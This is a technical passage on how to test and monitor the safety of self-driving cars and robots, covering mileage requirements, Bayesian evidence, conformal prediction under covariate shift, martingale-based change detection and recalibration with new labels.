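A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 11 billion miles in five years, but the result would apply only to the software the cars ran for all five years. The miles also have to resemble normal use. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that a company could easily accumulate miles on empty roads.

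The same paper proves that 1/p trials are too few for any deterministic test to reliably distinguish a car with accident probability p from one that never crashes, because the first car gets through that many trials without an accident about 37% of the time.

Earlier evidence can reduce the failure-free mileage required in road testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) examines conservative Bayesian inference, which uses this evidence but makes the most pessimistic assumption about whatever the evidence leaves open. In one comparison, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million.

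An example that gives this figure is an engineer who is already 90% sure that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the human rate. The odds that the car is safe enough then have to rise from 9 to 19:

9 × exp(0.99 × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n) = 19, so n ≈ 69 million

A safety proof could supply part of that initial 90%, if its assumptions are credible on the roads in question. Because the conservative method is pessimistic, it requires many more miles than the other methods when people die during the test. In the paper's example of 43 deaths, it requires 10 to 20 times as many.

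Run-time monitoring can also reduce the amount of testing, because it splits one very rare event into several more common ones. Suppose an assumption fails in 1 in 1,000 windows of time, the monitor misses 10% of these violations, and 20% of the missed ones cause an accident. The accident rate is then 2 in 100,000 windows. Confirming that rate directly would take 150,000 windows without an accident, whereas a few thousand trials could give a reasonable estimate of each of these three probabilities. But engineers would have to create most of the violations artificially, and those may be easier to detect than real ones.

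### Evidence takes time

Any vehicle, like the taxiing aircraft, has a last moment at which an intervention still works. If a monitor needs n observations at intervals of Δ seconds, and switching to the backup takes r seconds, then nΔ + r must be less than the time left before that moment.

Suppose a car's camera network starts to misjudge distances, a violation that occurs in 1 in 1,000 windows. The odds of a violation start at 1 to 999, so the log-odds must rise by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999, before a violation is as likely as not. If each image adds 0.5 on average, the monitor needs 14 images, or 1.4 seconds at ten images a second. If consecutive images are so alike that each adds only 0.1, it needs 69 images, or 6.9 seconds.

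Suppose an obstacle is 60 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. With braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 16 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 3.2 seconds. That is enough time for the 14 images to arrive, but not the 69. At 25 km/h, the car has 8.1 seconds, which is enough for either number of images.

Predicting further ahead gives more warning, but the predictions become less reliable. When the prediction horizon increased from 5 steps to 50, the AUC of Mao and colleagues' network fell from 0.986 to 0.897 on normal laps and from 0.834 to 0.547 in darkness.

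The experiment also shows that a camera-based monitor can be late to detect a fault in the controls. When commands are disturbed, individual images look normal at first and become unfamiliar only after the car has left its normal path. Because of these later images, the image score still separated the disturbed runs from normal laps with an AUC of 0.813. A second score, based mainly on the control signals and the predicted motion, did not significantly improve calibration, which favors simple monitors despite the delay.

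### Reweighting the old data

Engineers who know how the mix of inputs has changed can give more weight to the old data that resemble the new conditions. The standard method is weighted conformal prediction, from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Ordinary conformal prediction turns past errors into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The weighted version multiplies each past error's influence by

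w(x) = (probability of input x in the new environment) / (probability of x in the old one)

Suppose engineers have 1,000 calibration images, 950 taken in daylight and 50 at dusk, and the vehicle will now spend half its time at dusk. Each dusk image gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each daylight image a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. If the distance error exceeds one metre in 4% of the daylight images and 30% of the dusk images, weighting raises the estimated rate of such errors from 5.3% to 17%.

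The correction makes the estimate less precise because it now depends heavily on 50 images. The effective sample size, commonly computed as (Σw)² / Σw², falls from 1,000 to 190.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary ranges contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift but only 82.2% with one. The correct weights raised this to 90.8%, but with more variation between splits.

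The guarantee has demanding conditions:

- The relation between input and error stays the same. A wet lens that makes the network misread scenes it used to read correctly breaks this condition.
- Every kind of input in the new environment could also have occurred in the old one. No weight can compensate for a complete lack of night images.
- The engineers know the weights. In practice, they have to estimate them from many unlabelled images of the new environment.

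For camera images, the last condition is hard to meet. Dong and colleagues criticize weighting methods for being unstable when the weights are very large. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a small group of inputs has a weight of about 21 and all others about 0.99. The group therefore makes up roughly 0.05% of the old data and 1% of the new. Under a guarantee that depends on the largest weight, the calibration set counts as 21 times smaller, although the formula above would reduce it by only about 17%. The paper develops sharper guarantees for such cases.

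### Detecting the shift

The conformal test martingale in the earlier CARLA example bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Like the test by Kurečka and colleagues, it can raise an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of a false alarm to at most α, however long the test runs. To prove this, let the test start with a wealth of 1 and stop at the alarm. If nothing has changed, no bet is favourable, so the expected wealth at any time is at most 1. If the wealth reaches 1/α with probability q, the expected wealth is at least q/α, so q is at most α. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the false-alarm probability to 1%, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains.

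The standard test reacts slowly to a change that comes late. It compares each new image with all the images received so far, so images from after the change gradually become part of what counts as normal. The test's accumulated evidence can also fall before the change, and the test then has to make up the loss before it can detect the change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

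*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) compares new data with a fixed reference set and divides the initial wealth among many bettors, one starting at each observation. Each bettor holds its share in cash until it starts, and later bettors get smaller shares so that the shares add up to 1. The bettor that starts after 8,000 observations has about a millionth of the wealth. To reach 20, the threshold for α = 0.05, its log-wealth has to grow by about 16.7, compared with 3.0 for a single bettor that starts at the beginning with all the wealth. This handicap is large but grows only with the logarithm of the waiting time, and Liu and colleagues prove that no test with this kind of false-alarm guarantee can avoid logarithmic growth.

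The method was tested on the uncertainty scores of an image classifier that processed 8,000 clean images and then corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier fixed-reference method. The new test detected 82% of the changes within 100 images, while the earlier tests detected none. At ten images a second, the median delay is about five seconds, and it would probably be longer if consecutive images were similar. That is too slow for most emergency stops but fast enough to switch a car to a more cautious driving mode.

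Engineers can avoid the growing delay by accepting occasional false alarms and limiting their average frequency, instead of limiting the chance of ever having one. The best possible delay in Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's analysis is then about ln γ / K, where γ is the average number of observations before a false alarm and K measures how much one observation reveals about the change. In their simulated example, K is 0.72. Allowing one false alarm per 10,000 observations, or every 17 minutes at ten images a second, gives a delay of about 13 observations. Allowing one per 10 million, or about every 12 days, gives a delay of about 22.

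All these guarantees rely on conditions that often don't hold for robots. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that robot data are correlated in time and change with wear and sensor drift. Its detector reduces each run to a single score, so that correlation within a run matters less. This works for judging finished runs, but an alarm during a run must still account for the correlation.

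Tests for change also don't measure harm, as the earlier experiments with unfamiliar images showed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that standard conformal martingales can miss a harmful shift that was present from the start, because the data then never change. Using a fixed reference set solves this problem. To ignore harmless changes, *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses bets to test the claim that the system's expected loss stays below a limit. The vehicle then has to observe its losses, which often requires knowing the right answer.

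### Recalibrating with fresh labels

An alarm shows that the old confidence may be wrong, but not what the new one should be. To find the new value, engineers need data from the new environment, labeled with whether the assumption held. These labels can correct the confidence even when two environments look identical, because they show how often each environment occurs.

*VLAConf* (2026) tested this on a monitor that estimates whether a robot will complete its task. The researchers changed the objects, lighting, camera position and other conditions, and recalibrated the monitor with Platt scaling for each changed set of tests. Its confidence remained informative, but when they changed the lighting or the meaning of the task for one of the robot controllers, its probabilities scored badly even though the robot usually succeeded. The researchers suspect the cause was a few failures that the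 monitor had rated as near-certain successes. Such failures matter most for safety, and a short recalibration includes few of them.

The number of labels needed depends on what has changed. Measuring a frequency near 0.8 to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 independent cases, so checking ten confidence levels separately could take up to 2,500. If only the frequency of violations has changed, a single estimate of that frequency is enough, but it may still be rough. In the opening example, 250 labels might show that the assumption now holds between 15% and 25% of the time. The correct confidence for an output of 0.8 would then lie between 0.41 and 0.57.

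As with the road-object detector, the labels also need a reliable source. Mao and colleagues got theirs from an overhead camera that tracked a marker on the car, a setup that no public road provides. Labels that people add afterwards can help only in later fog that resembles the fog in which the data was recorded.
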